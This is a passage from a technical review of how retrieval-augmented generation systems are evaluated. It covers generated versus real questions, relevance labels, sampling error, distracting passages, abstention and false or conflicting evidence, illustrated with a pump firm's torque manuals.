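A compromise is to let the model label the easy cases and send the rest to people. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes research that uses the model's confidence to decide which cases are easy. But the small models that Yu and colleagues tested were, on average, more than 95% confident in their yes-or-no labels whether they were right or wrong, so confidence is a poor way to choose which labels an expert should check, at least for models of that size.

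### Questions written from the documents

Test designers can avoid most of the labelling by having a language model write each question from a passage and counting that passage as the right one, as Gajjar and Shah did. But the model tends to reuse terms from the passage it has just read. Given the torque table, it might write "What tightening torque applies to M12 flange bolts on the model B pump?", whereas a technician might type "flange bolts how tight".

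In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) measured the difference for a chatbot at a Warsaw university faculty. They generated one set of questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and collected another by asking students what they had recently needed to know.

| | Generated questions | Student questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
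| Different sources needed | 165 | 53 |
| Questions with no single source to find | 0% | 49% |
| Right source in the top five | 82–90% | 53–55% |

The last row covers three retriever set-ups and, for the students, only the 165 questions with a source to find. Even the students' lower scores overstate how well the retrievers work, because a program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested sources would have scored 54.5%, the same as the best retriever.

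The generated questions also gave a hybrid of BM25 and embeddings an advantage over embeddings alone, by 89.6% to 84.9%. That advantage disappeared on the students' questions, where the hybrid scored 52.7% and embeddings alone 54.5%, while the hybrid took 1.7 times as long. The difference in those scores amounts to only three questions, so it does not show that the hybrid is worse. Kucia and Gawlik explain that BM25 benefits from the many keywords in long generated questions and has little to match in a query such as "Timetable?" The result may not apply to part numbers, because a technician's query such as "SK-4410" gives BM25 a more distinctive term to match.

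Real questions may also need more than one passage. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, compared generated and human questions on four collections, two of them from the software company Pega. They used each kind of question to rank four retriever settings, which differed mainly in how many passages the model received. The two rankings were similar on most measures of answer quality but hardly agreed on the Ragas version of context precision, with an average tau of 0.08. The top passage was usually enough for generated questions, so every setting scored well on them, but the single-passage setting fell behind on most sets of human questions.

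Using a different model to write the questions probably won't help. *RAGalyst* (2025) had three models each write 500 questions about US Army documents and found little sign that the choice of model biased the results. All three wrote from the documents, so they could share the same advantage over a real user. Generated questions remain useful for checking that a retriever can reach every part of a collection, including parts users rarely ask about.

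### What "relevant" can mean

A relevance label compresses several judgments into one. Suppose the reference answer to the flange question is "85 N·m, but not for stainless steel bolts." Four passages from the pump collection could each count as relevant under some definition:

| Passage | On the right topic | Supports part of the reference answer | Gives the right torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening order, revision 4 | Yes | No | No |
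| Safety note on stainless steel, revision 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Torque table, revision 3 | Yes | Yes, if it has the same exception | No |
| Torque table, revision 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third passage is the most dangerous. It is the right clause from the wrong edition, and it would pass the test used by Ru and colleagues because it supports the claim about stainless steel. The figure of 65 beside that claim would not change the passage's label. Ru and colleagues acknowledge that a relevant passage can also contain misleading information.

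Expert labels can have the same gap. Fernandes and colleagues defined a partially relevant document as one that mentions the topic or deals with a related subject without fully meeting the need, so the grade covers both a passage that only shares the topic and one that contains half the answer. Their definitions also do not mention whether a rule is still in force, although 840 of the documents have an end date. The models that graded the documents received only the text of each rule, not the field recording whether it had been revoked.

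Labelling larger units of text hides more retrieval errors. Kucia and Gawlik labelled whole pages and documents, so a retriever could score a success by returning part of a relevant page or document that does not contain the answer. For the pump firm, a more useful label would record separately whether a passage is on the topic, contains the needed fact, and comes from the right edition.

### Sampling error and what averages hide

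Even with perfect labels, a score from a limited number of questions is only an estimate. Suppose a retriever puts the right passage in its top five for 194 of 200 questions, or 97%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for its long-run success rate:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.97, *n* is 200, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 93.6% to 98.6%, so the true failure rate could be from about one question in 70 to one in 16. A second retriever that scored 95% would have an interval of 91.0% to 97.3%, which overlaps the first. If both answered the same questions, comparing them question by question would be more sensitive. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many questions.

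The Wilson formula applies to success rates. For averages such as nDCG, researchers often use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new sets of questions from the original set and records how much the average varies. Both methods assume that the test questions are a random sample of the questions users will ask. Neither can detect wrong labels or types of question missing from the test.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose ten of the 200 questions concern superseded revisions that some pumps still require, and all six failures are among them. The retriever then succeeds on only 40% of those ten and on all the others. With only ten questions, the 95% interval for that 40% runs from about 17% to 69%, so the test gives only a very rough estimate of performance on them. Such questions are rare, so a random sample of users' questions will usually contain few of them. But a technician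 working on an old pump may depend on the manual most, since nobody remembers the figures.

Klearman and colleagues found uneven coverage of this kind in NFCorpus. They used a language model to extract the concepts in each document and grouped these into 326 topics. 26 of the topics covered 17.3% of the documents but only 1.1% of the test questions. One of them, immune cells and their functions, had 122 documents and one question. Retrievers also tended to do worse on these topics, but their lower scores barely affected the average.

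Adding more questions of the same kind would not correct this. If *w* is a topic's share of real questions, *v* its share of test questions and *s* the retriever's score on it, the average is off by

Σ (*v* − *w*) × *s*, summed over the topics

A larger test reduces random error but leaves this bias unchanged if each topic's share of the questions stays the same. The weighting can also change which model looks better. Klearman and colleagues compared embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere on 1,000 resampled versions of the NFCorpus test. OpenAI's model won 32.2% of the time when every question had equal weight and 63.3% of the time when every topic had equal weight.

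Giving each topic equal weight is not always right either. The Warsaw students asked about only 53 sources, and a quarter of their answerable questions concerned the academic calendar, so a test spread evenly over the documents would be a poor measure of the service most of them received. Neither weighting reflects how serious an error is. A wrong torque matters more to the pump firm than a wrong warranty date, so the firm would need to write extra questions about torques, exceptions and old revisions, and report the score for each group separately.

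## Passages on the right topic that lack the answer

Suppose the technician asks for the flange bolt torque on model B and the retriever returns the torque table for model A. The table has the same layout, bolt names and unit as model B's table, but it gives 70 N·m where model B needs 85. It is a distractor, a passage that is related to the question but lacks the answer and may mislead the language model. If the indexing software has cut off the heading "Model A", nothing in the passage shows that the figure is for a different pump.

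The plausible figure may also come from the wrong edition, such as the 65 N·m in revision 3, or the wrong condition, such as the torque for lubricated threads in clause 7.3. An irrelevant passage, such as one from the firm's holiday policy, usually does less harm because it contains nothing that could be mistaken for a torque.

### Related passages and random ones

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) drew attention to this difference in *The Power of Noise*. They tested four models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with the Wikipedia passage that answers it and with other passages. Some of these were the retriever's highest-ranked passages without the answer, and others were chosen at random from a collection of 21 million. The table shows the accuracy of one model, Llama 2 7B, when the passage containing the answer was next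 to the question.

| Passages added | Related, without the answer | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| 14 | 41.2% | 58.6% |
| 18 | 37.8% | 55.9% |

Adding a single related passage lowered accuracy by almost 14 points. Random passages reduced it less, and larger numbers of them even seemed to improve it. But when the passage containing the answer came first, far from the question, four random passages lowered accuracy to 31.1%.

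Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced these results and traced the apparent benefit of random passages to the test set-up. In the original test, models were told to use at most five tokens, the software cut replies off after 15, and the prompt lacked the chat format that some of the models expect. Under these conditions, the newer Llama 3 8B answered only 14.6% of questions correctly from the right passage alone, mostly because it produced blanks. With 12 random passages added, it answered 68.7% correctly. After the team fixed the format, simplified the instruction and allowed 100 tokens, the model scored 87.0% with no random passages and 85.1% with 14. Four other models also lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points.

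Random passages therefore seem to do little harm in a well-configured system, but operators have no reason to add them. Mazuryk and colleagues confirmed the harm from related passages only under the original conditions, so those conditions may also partly explain the 14-point loss.

### Measuring the distracting effect

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced the two categories with a score. They show a model the question and one irrelevant passage, and tell it to decline if the passage does not contain the answer. Then

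distracting effect = 1 − P(the model declines | question, passage)

If the model declines to answer nine times in ten when it is given the pump's warranty terms, their distracting effect is 0.1. If it declines only once in ten when it is given model A's torque table, the table's distracting effect is 0.9.

The team used 4,700 questions from four general-knowledge datasets and seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They excluded every passage that stated or implied the right answer, then scored how distracting the irrelevant ones were. Passages ranked in mostly the same order across models, but their scores differed. One passage, written for the test by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, called it a misconception that the song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It scored 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for the 70-billion-parameter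 Llama. When Falcon-3-3B received this passage after the one with the right answer, it still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

The score wrongly counts a model as distracted when the model ignores the passage and answers correctly from memory, so Amiraz and colleagues use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question. It still predicts errors. Adding a passage that scored above 0.8 to a prompt that already contained the right passage lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model.

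### Why a better retriever can leave worse errors

Amiraz and colleagues also found that irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting than those further down. Adding a reranker raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages in the top five. A strong retriever removes plainly unrelated passages, such as a holiday policy, that a weaker one might return and the language model could easily ignore. The wrong passages that remain rank highly because they closely resemble an answer, and this resemblance can also mislead the language model.

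Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, measured how common such passages are. They tested four retriever set-ups on three sets of general-knowledge questions. They used Qwen 2.5 7B both to score the passages and to answer the questions, and called a passage highly distracting if its distracting effect exceeded 0.8.

| Retriever | Questions with a highly distracting passage in the top ten | Correct answers from the top ten |
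|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| BM25, then reranked | 59.6% | 59.9% |
| Embeddings | 62.8% | 69.3% |
| Embeddings, then reranked | 65.5% | 70.2% |

The two columns rise together. Better retrievers return highly distracting passages more often, but they also find the answer more often, and that benefit outweighs the harm. The pump firm should therefore keep its reranker but expect the remaining errors to be harder to spot. A technician would notice an answer about holidays but might well accept a wrong torque of 70 N·m.

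The paper overstates its result when it concludes that retrievers return passages that degrade accuracy for more than 60% of questions. It classes a passage as highly distracting based on how the model responds when the prompt contains no other passage. When the prompt also contains the answer, the model often still answers correctly.

### Does the order of passages matter?

An earlier and better-known explanation for such errors is that models overlook text in the middle of a long prompt. *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) summarises the original "lost in the middle" experiments, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 1.3 and two open models did best when the relevant text came at the beginning or end. Moving the right document to the middle could lower GPT-3.5's score by more than 20 points. This suggests that putting the highest-ranked passages at the beginning and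 end of the prompt would be an easy remedy.

Cuconasu and colleagues tested in 2025 how the position of retrieved passages affects answers. Position had a small effect when they placed one relevant passage among four that were barely distracting. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 82.7% of questions correctly with the relevant passage last and 79.0% with it second. A highly distracting passage also did more damage at either end than in the middle.

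They then compared several orders of passages that a retriever had actually returned, including two orders designed around the model's preferred positions. With the top five passages from the best retriever, the better of these two scored 71.7%, compared with 71.0% for a random shuffle. Across all the models and retrievers, only one designed order beat shuffling by a statistically significant margin. This is probably because the top-ranked passages include both the answer and the worst distractors, so moving them to a favoured position promotes both.

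Position also matters less for newer models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed one document containing the answer at five positions among 19 random ones. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4 still had a gap of 6.2 points. Letting two DeepSeek models reason before answering made their results more even. Because the other documents were random, the experiment does not show how position interacts with distractors in these models.

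### Whole documents and newer models

Most of these experiments used short Wikipedia passages. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested entire documents, such as product manuals, financial reports and research papers. Each model answered 270 human-written questions about 85 documents, given the source document alone or with two or four others. The added documents were either on the same topic and checked to exclude the answer, or picked at random from the distractors chosen for other questions, so that both kinds were similar in length and type. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model marked correct.

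| Documents added | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Two on the same topic | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Two random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Four on the same topic | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| Four random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

Documents on the same topic lowered gpt-5-mini's score by three to four points more than random ones did, a significant difference when Luo and colleagues pooled the two sizes. Length alone had a weaker effect. Four random documents roughly tripled the amount of text but lowered gpt-5-mini's score by only 1.5 points. Grok-4.3 lost 6.2 points with four documents on the same topic and 3.7 with four random ones, so length may explain much of its loss. Gemini-3.5-flash's score barely changed. The team ran each test only once, and the documents on the same topic were slightly longer than the random ones,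 so they treat the results as an indication of the effect's direction, not a precise measurement of its size.

These losses are small compared with those in *The Power of Noise*, but they may understate the risk for the pump firm. To avoid near-duplicates, the team rejected any distractor that shared too much of its vocabulary with the source. That check would probably have excluded the manual for model A, which may repeat nearly every sentence in the manual for model B.

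Distractors written to mislead can do far more damage. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested models with distractors that a language model had written for each question. On MultihopRAG, whose questions require facts from several documents, these distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0, while a random document lowered it only to 81.0. The results varied widely between models and question sets. On the same questions, gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse with the random document than with the tailored distractor. On another set, SealQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less than two points. All of these are reasoning models, and their accuracy tended to fall as their reasoning grew longer, so extra reasoning does not reliably protect against distractors.

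### How few distractors it takes

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) varied the share of distractors in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, enough for about a thousand short passages. One passage held the answer, and the rest were on-topic distractors mixed with either random passages or meaningless filler. With Qwen2.5-7B and filler, the first 10% of distractors caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy on Natural Questions, compared with the 10% expected if every distractor did equal harm.

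They explain this through attention, the set of weights that determines how much each part of the prompt influences the next word. The weights add up to 1, so passages compete for them. If *p* is the share of distractors among the other passages, the weight on the right passage is approximately

1 / (1 + (1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × *b*)

Here *a* is the combined attention the other passages would receive, relative to the right one, if they were all filler, and *b* is the same ratio if they were all distractors. Measurements in Llama-3.1-8B put *b* at about 340 times *a*. If *a* were 1, the right passage would receive 50% of the attention with no distractors, 2.8% when a tenth of the others were distractors, and 0.3% when all of them were. Almost all of the fall comes from the first tenth. Accuracy falls much less steeply than attention, so the formula explains the shape of the decline in accuracy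 better than its size.

If the retriever returns five passages, one distractor makes up a fifth of them. The experiment used much longer prompts, but it suggests that removing three out of four distractors may recover less than three quarters of the loss.

### Choosing k

The simplest way to reduce distractors is to retrieve fewer passages, but this increases the risk of missing the answer. In *The Power of Noise*, three to five passages worked best. In *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers were best with three passages for a materials science collection and five for one on adjuvants (substances that strengthen the response to a vaccine), and got worse with more. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), raising the number of passages from two to five increased the share of questions with the right evidence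 from 72.6% to 83.4%, but the answers did not improve steadily.

In other collections, a larger *k* gives better results. *AuthTrace* (2026) tested questions about the works of single authors, including questions that draw on many documents. As *k* rose from 5 to 15, a smaller share of the passages supported the answer, but correctness kept improving because better coverage helped more than the extra distractors hurt.

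The best *k* also depends on how success is measured. In a 50-question pilot, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) found that retrieving more passages produced more correct answers but fewer that were both correct and correctly cited. A technician who has to check a torque against the manual needs a correct answer with a correct citation. A small *k* makes sense for that question because one table holds the answer, while a question about which pumps a recall affects needs a much larger *k*. None of these results gives a value that works everywhere, so the firm could set *k* by type of question and test each setting on its own documents.

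### Filtering and training

A filter can discard distractors after retrieval, but it must catch nearly all of them. Gao and colleagues started with prompts of about 131,000 tokens and removed either distractors or random passages in steps. Down to 47,000 tokens, removing either kind improved accuracy by nearly the same amount, so the gain came from shortening the prompt. Removing distractors was clearly better only when almost none were left. A cut-off based on retrieval scores is unlikely to remove that many, because distractors score highly. Filtering by pump model and revision before the search would remove model A's table, but not the lubricated-thread torque from the right manual.

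Searching again can also make the error worse. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) describes runs on chemistry questions in which a system fixed on a similar but irrelevant family of compounds and kept searching for it. Accuracy was 30.9% in those runs and 84.8% in the others. This failure may be more likely on harder questions, which could explain part of the gap.

Training a model to resist distractors has had mixed results. Amiraz and colleagues trained two Llama models on 800 questions paired with highly distracting passages. For half of the questions, none of the passages contained the answer. Accuracy was up to 7.5 points higher than after training on ordinary retrieved passages. Lee and colleagues found that training on example answers lowered average scores in most of their tests, while rewarding a model for identifying useful evidence raised them. With that reward, Qwen3-4B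 still gained only about three to four points on the three retrieval sets with tailored distractors.

Most of the gain that Amiraz and colleagues report came from questions where no retrieved passage contained the answer. On Natural Questions, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 32.0% of these correctly, up from 19.9% after training on reranked passages. When the answer was present, its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 59.8%. The training made the model better at ignoring the passages and answering from memory, which doesn't help when a torque value appears only in the firm's own manuals.

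## Missing, false and conflicting evidence

Even if a model ignores every distractor, it still needs something to answer from. Suppose the technician asks again for the flange bolt torque on model B under revision 4, where the right value is 85 N·m. The retrieved passages can fail the model in three ways:

| Evidence | What the passages contain | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The tightening order and wrench instructions, but no torque | Reply that the passages do not give the torque |
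| False | The revision 4 table, in which a misprint gives 58 N·m | Question the figure, if anything gives reason to |
| Conflicting | The misprinted table and a correction notice that gives 85 N·m | Recognise that the notice overrides the table |

The model should abstain when the evidence is missing, which it can determine from the passages alone. If the evidence is false or conflicting, the model has to judge what is true, and the passages may contain nothing to base that judgment on.

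### When is the evidence sufficient?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is false. The definition therefore works in a live system, where nobody knows the right answer in advance, but a misprinted torque table also counts as sufficient.

Text that supports two answers is sufficient only if it also contains the information needed to choose between them. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. Text that says only that he lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, since that means the Paris in France.

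When given the definition and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult question-and-text pairs. The table shows how four models from 2024 answered the same questions.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
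| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Only 52 of the questions came with too little text to answer them, so each one accounts for about two percentage points in the right half of the table. Even so, most of the models gave a wrong answer to more than a third of the questions they should have declined.

Retrieval can also make a model less likely to abstain. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without retrieval and on 18.6% with it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Part of this drop is welcome, since the passages did answer many of the questions, but the models also became more likely to answer when the passages did not contain enough information.

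Joren and colleagues advise against the simplest remedy, abstaining whenever the retrieved text is insufficient. On larger sets of general-knowledge questions, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions for which the text was insufficient. Often the model had learned the answer in training, could supply a missing step, or had a fair chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question.

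Their own method combines the sufficiency label with the language model's rating of its own confidence. A logistic regression model uses both to predict whether the answer is wrong, and the system abstains when the predicted risk passes a threshold the operator chooses. This raised accuracy on the questions answered by 2% to 10%. The gain was largest for Gemma on one set of multi-step questions and absent for the same model on another.

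The pump firm has less reason to compromise. Its technicians need to check each torque value against a source page, so the firm can reasonably require enough text to support every answer.

### Do newer models abstain better?

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models with an out-of-date index, a situation that every maintained collection faces. They indexed the wiki of the video game *Minecraft* as it stood on 31 March 2025. They wrote 700 questions that this index could answer and 300 about features that the wiki documented only later. They ran some models both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 set-ups.

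| Retrieval | Admitted not knowing, unanswerable questions | Accuracy, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

A single search helped models recognise what they did not know, whereas Joren and colleagues found the opposite. The questions may explain the difference. For example, a model given passages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour can notice that copper is missing.

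Further searches undid part of this benefit and added almost nothing to accuracy. GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after searching again it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. Agents that searched repeatedly did far better on BrowseComp-Plus, where the collection always held the evidence. When the evidence is missing, each new search brings in more distractors. Adding query rewriting and a reranker also lowered the rate of honest abstention in all 12 models tested. Thakur and colleagues caution that their design cannot separate the effect of new searches from the effect of a longer prompt.

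In many of the failures, the model did not invent an answer but treated the absence of something from its sources as proof that it does not exist, which Thakur and colleagues call premise denial. Asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item exists and that the answer was therefore none. If the pump firm launches a model D before anyone indexes its manual, the system could tell a technician that there is no model D.

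Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with the rate of honest abstention. The result for release date changes if premise denials count as abstentions. The prompt did not warn the models that the game might contain newer items, and adding such a warning might reduce the denials.

Older tests also found that abstention does not necessarily improve with other abilities. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that models could answer and damaged the question or text in one of six ways, such as removing a needed fact, adding a contradiction or making the wording ambiguous. With a single document, Claude Sonnet 4 did best of more than 30 models, correctly refusing 73.0% of the damaged questions. With several documents, it correctly refused only 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, refused 47.4%.

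These figures reflect strict scoring, in which a refusal counted only if the model also named the right defect. Models identified missing information most easily, and often gave it as the reason when the real problem was something else. A technician who reads "the manual does not give this torque" when the manual gives two different torques will look for a missing value instead of checking which one is correct.

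Muhamed and colleagues conclude that larger models are no better at refusing, but their results are mixed. Refusal accuracy rose from 5.1% to 19.3% across the sizes of one model family and tripled between two sizes of Llama 3.1, while a third family stayed below 17% at every size. Extra reasoning improved Claude Sonnet 4's refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. One reason may be that a model can recognise during its reasoning that information is missing and still give a definite answer, as *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) suggests.

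A system can also abstain too often. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made in the single-document test, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that models differ widely in how often they decline answerable questions, and that the small Llama 3.1 8B was among those that declined too readily.

Training a model to abstain mostly reduces one error, answering unanswerable questions, while increasing another, declining answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, which its developers had trained to abstain. It abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its base model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. When Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on examples that included "I don't know", it abstained less often than before. An operator should measure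 both errors, because a system that declined every question would score perfectly on the unanswerable ones.

### A single false passage

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) compared missing and false evidence directly, using a benchmark called GRAB-RAG. It puts the same question to a model with four different sets of five passages:

- **Supportive:** every passage comes from a source that answers the question.
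- **Degraded:** two of the five are distractors.
- **Missing:** all five are distractors.
- **Misleading:** four are distractors, and one is an answer-bearing passage in which software has replaced the answer with a false one.

For example, one altered passage dated Mount Etna's last eruption to 1997 instead of 16 March 2017. Software could make a suitable replacement for 532 of the 1,000 general-knowledge questions. In a manual check of 200 of these, 87% of the altered passages read naturally or nearly so.

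The three models, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, were small. When told to abstain if the passages lacked enough information, they answered at most 1% of the missing-evidence questions in any combination of model and question set. (Setiawan's text gives a looser limit of 3%.) With the same instruction, they answered an average of 41.6% of questions when the passages were misleading. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct.

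Results vary widely around the average, from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that changing one name in a chain of facts often creates an inconsistency that a model can detect. A question about a single fact, such as a torque value, involves no chain of facts for a false answer to contradict.

Setiawan tried five set-ups. The last column shows the share of questions that a model declined under each set-up, out of those it had answered correctly from supportive passages under the plain instruction to abstain. For the plain instruction itself, this share is zero by definition.

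| Set-up | Answered, misleading passages | Answered, supportive passages | Good answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Instruction to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Comparison with the model's own answer | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Contradiction check on the passages | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

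Asking the models to reason first changed little because they were still reasoning about the wrong question. The misleading passage contains enough information that it would count as sufficient under the definition in *Sufficient Context*. The prompts also told the models to use only the passages provided, so a model that repeated the planted error was following its instructions, and its answer was faithful to the passages but incorrect. GRAB-RAG counts every answer as a failure when the passage is misleading, including the few correct ones.

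For the comparison in the fourth row, the model answers the same question again without any passages. If it gives a different answer and rates its confidence at 50 out of 100 or higher, the system abstains. The check in the fifth row also starts from the model's answer without passages, but a separate program looks for any passage that contradicts it. This check tolerates more variation in wording, which probably explains why it discards fewer good answers.

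Both checks can discard good answers because they rely on the models' poor recall. Without passages, the models answered only 12.0% of the 532 questions correctly. When a passage contained a planted error, the recalled answer was therefore usually wrong in a different way, and the system abstained as intended. But a wrong recalled answer disagrees with a correct passage just as readily, and the system then rejects the correct answer. Neither check detects a planted error that matches the recalled answer.

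The checks would probably have no effect for the pump firm, because a model that has never seen the firm's manuals should have no confident memory of the torque, and both checks then accept the answer from the passages. Something similar happened with Phi on HotpotQA. It declined 95% of the questions when it had no passages, and the checks lowered its answer rate on misleading passages only from 13.6% to 13.0%. Setiawan presents both checks as ways to diagnose the problem, not as solutions, and suggests looking for agreement with other passages or running a second, independent search.

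False passages can also be planted deliberately, and a system that cannot detect an honest misprint has little protection against them.

### Retrieved text against model memory

When a model has information about the subject from its training, that information can conflict with the retrieved text. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested which of the two models follow. They collected 1,294 questions, each with a document that answers it, including 249 on drug doses from a reference work for clinicians. They then altered the answers in the documents by varying amounts, multiplying some numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10.

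GPT-4o adopted a document's wrong answer 60.8% of the time when its own answer was right, compared with 31.3% for Claude Opus. Both models adopted the document's answer about 90% of the time when it was right and their own was wrong, so Claude's lower rate was not simply a general tendency to ignore documents.

Models accepted small errors more readily than large ones. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the reference work gives as 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It accepted an altered document that gave 45 mg, but when the document gave 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. The torque of 65 N·m in revision 3 is about three quarters of the right value, which is easily close enough to look plausible. Out-of-date figures in technical documents will often be like this, since a revision seldom changes a value tenfold.

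Retrieving more documents reduced the influence of the false one. With four additional documents in the prompt, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2% with one document. But Claude Opus's accuracy with a correct document also fell, from 93.9% to 84.3%.

These models are now old, but newer ones are no less likely to accept false context by default. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and their makers, each preceded by one sentence that confidently stated a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models repeated that answer. The last two columns cover 100 of the questions.

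| Model | Sentence alone | After the model had first given its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

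The models' lack of knowledge explains only part of this. GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly on its own, but in a variant that reminded it of its earlier answer, it accepted the false sentence equally often whether that answer had been right or wrong. When models had already given an answer in an earlier turn, they accepted false sentences less often for well-known facts. Claude, for example, accepted them on 95.3% of the most obscure questions and 71.7% of the most popular.

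The prompt's instruction had the largest effect in the experiment. When it warned that the document might contain errors and told the models to use their own knowledge, the three commercial models resisted nearly every false sentence. Operators usually want the opposite instruction, to rely only on the document, because it discourages a model from inventing a torque value. But that instruction also stops the model from using its knowledge of a subject, which is its only defence against a false passage. This doesn't matter for the firm's private manuals, which the model hasn't seen in training. For a published standard that it has seen, it might be better to let the model answer from the text and report separately if the text seems wrong.

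Jeripity Venkata also suggests why earlier studies disagree. In research from 2021, models kept their own answers about 47% of the time, while in a later study they followed the false text about 96% of the time. The earlier researchers swapped one name for another and left the rest of the passage unchanged, so it still contained clues to the original name. The later researchers used false passages that a model had written to be coherent. This explanation is plausible, but the new experiment did not test it because it did not vary the quality of the false text.

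*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that retrieved text persuades models least on facts that change over time. If this holds, it is a problem for anyone who uses retrieval to keep up with regulations, because on such facts the text is most likely to be right and the model's memory out of date. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but used mostly stable facts and a cruder measure of change, the number of edits to a database entry.

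### How far the small-model results carry over

GRAB-RAG's central result, that models accept a lone false passage, probably applies to much stronger models. The commercial models in Jeripity Venkata's 2026 test accepted false statements even more readily than Setiawan's small ones. But Jeripity Venkata did not invite the models to abstain and used a single invented sentence instead of a realistic set of passages. Setiawan did not test any large models, so it is still unknown how often a current frontier model would abstain when given a misleading passage.

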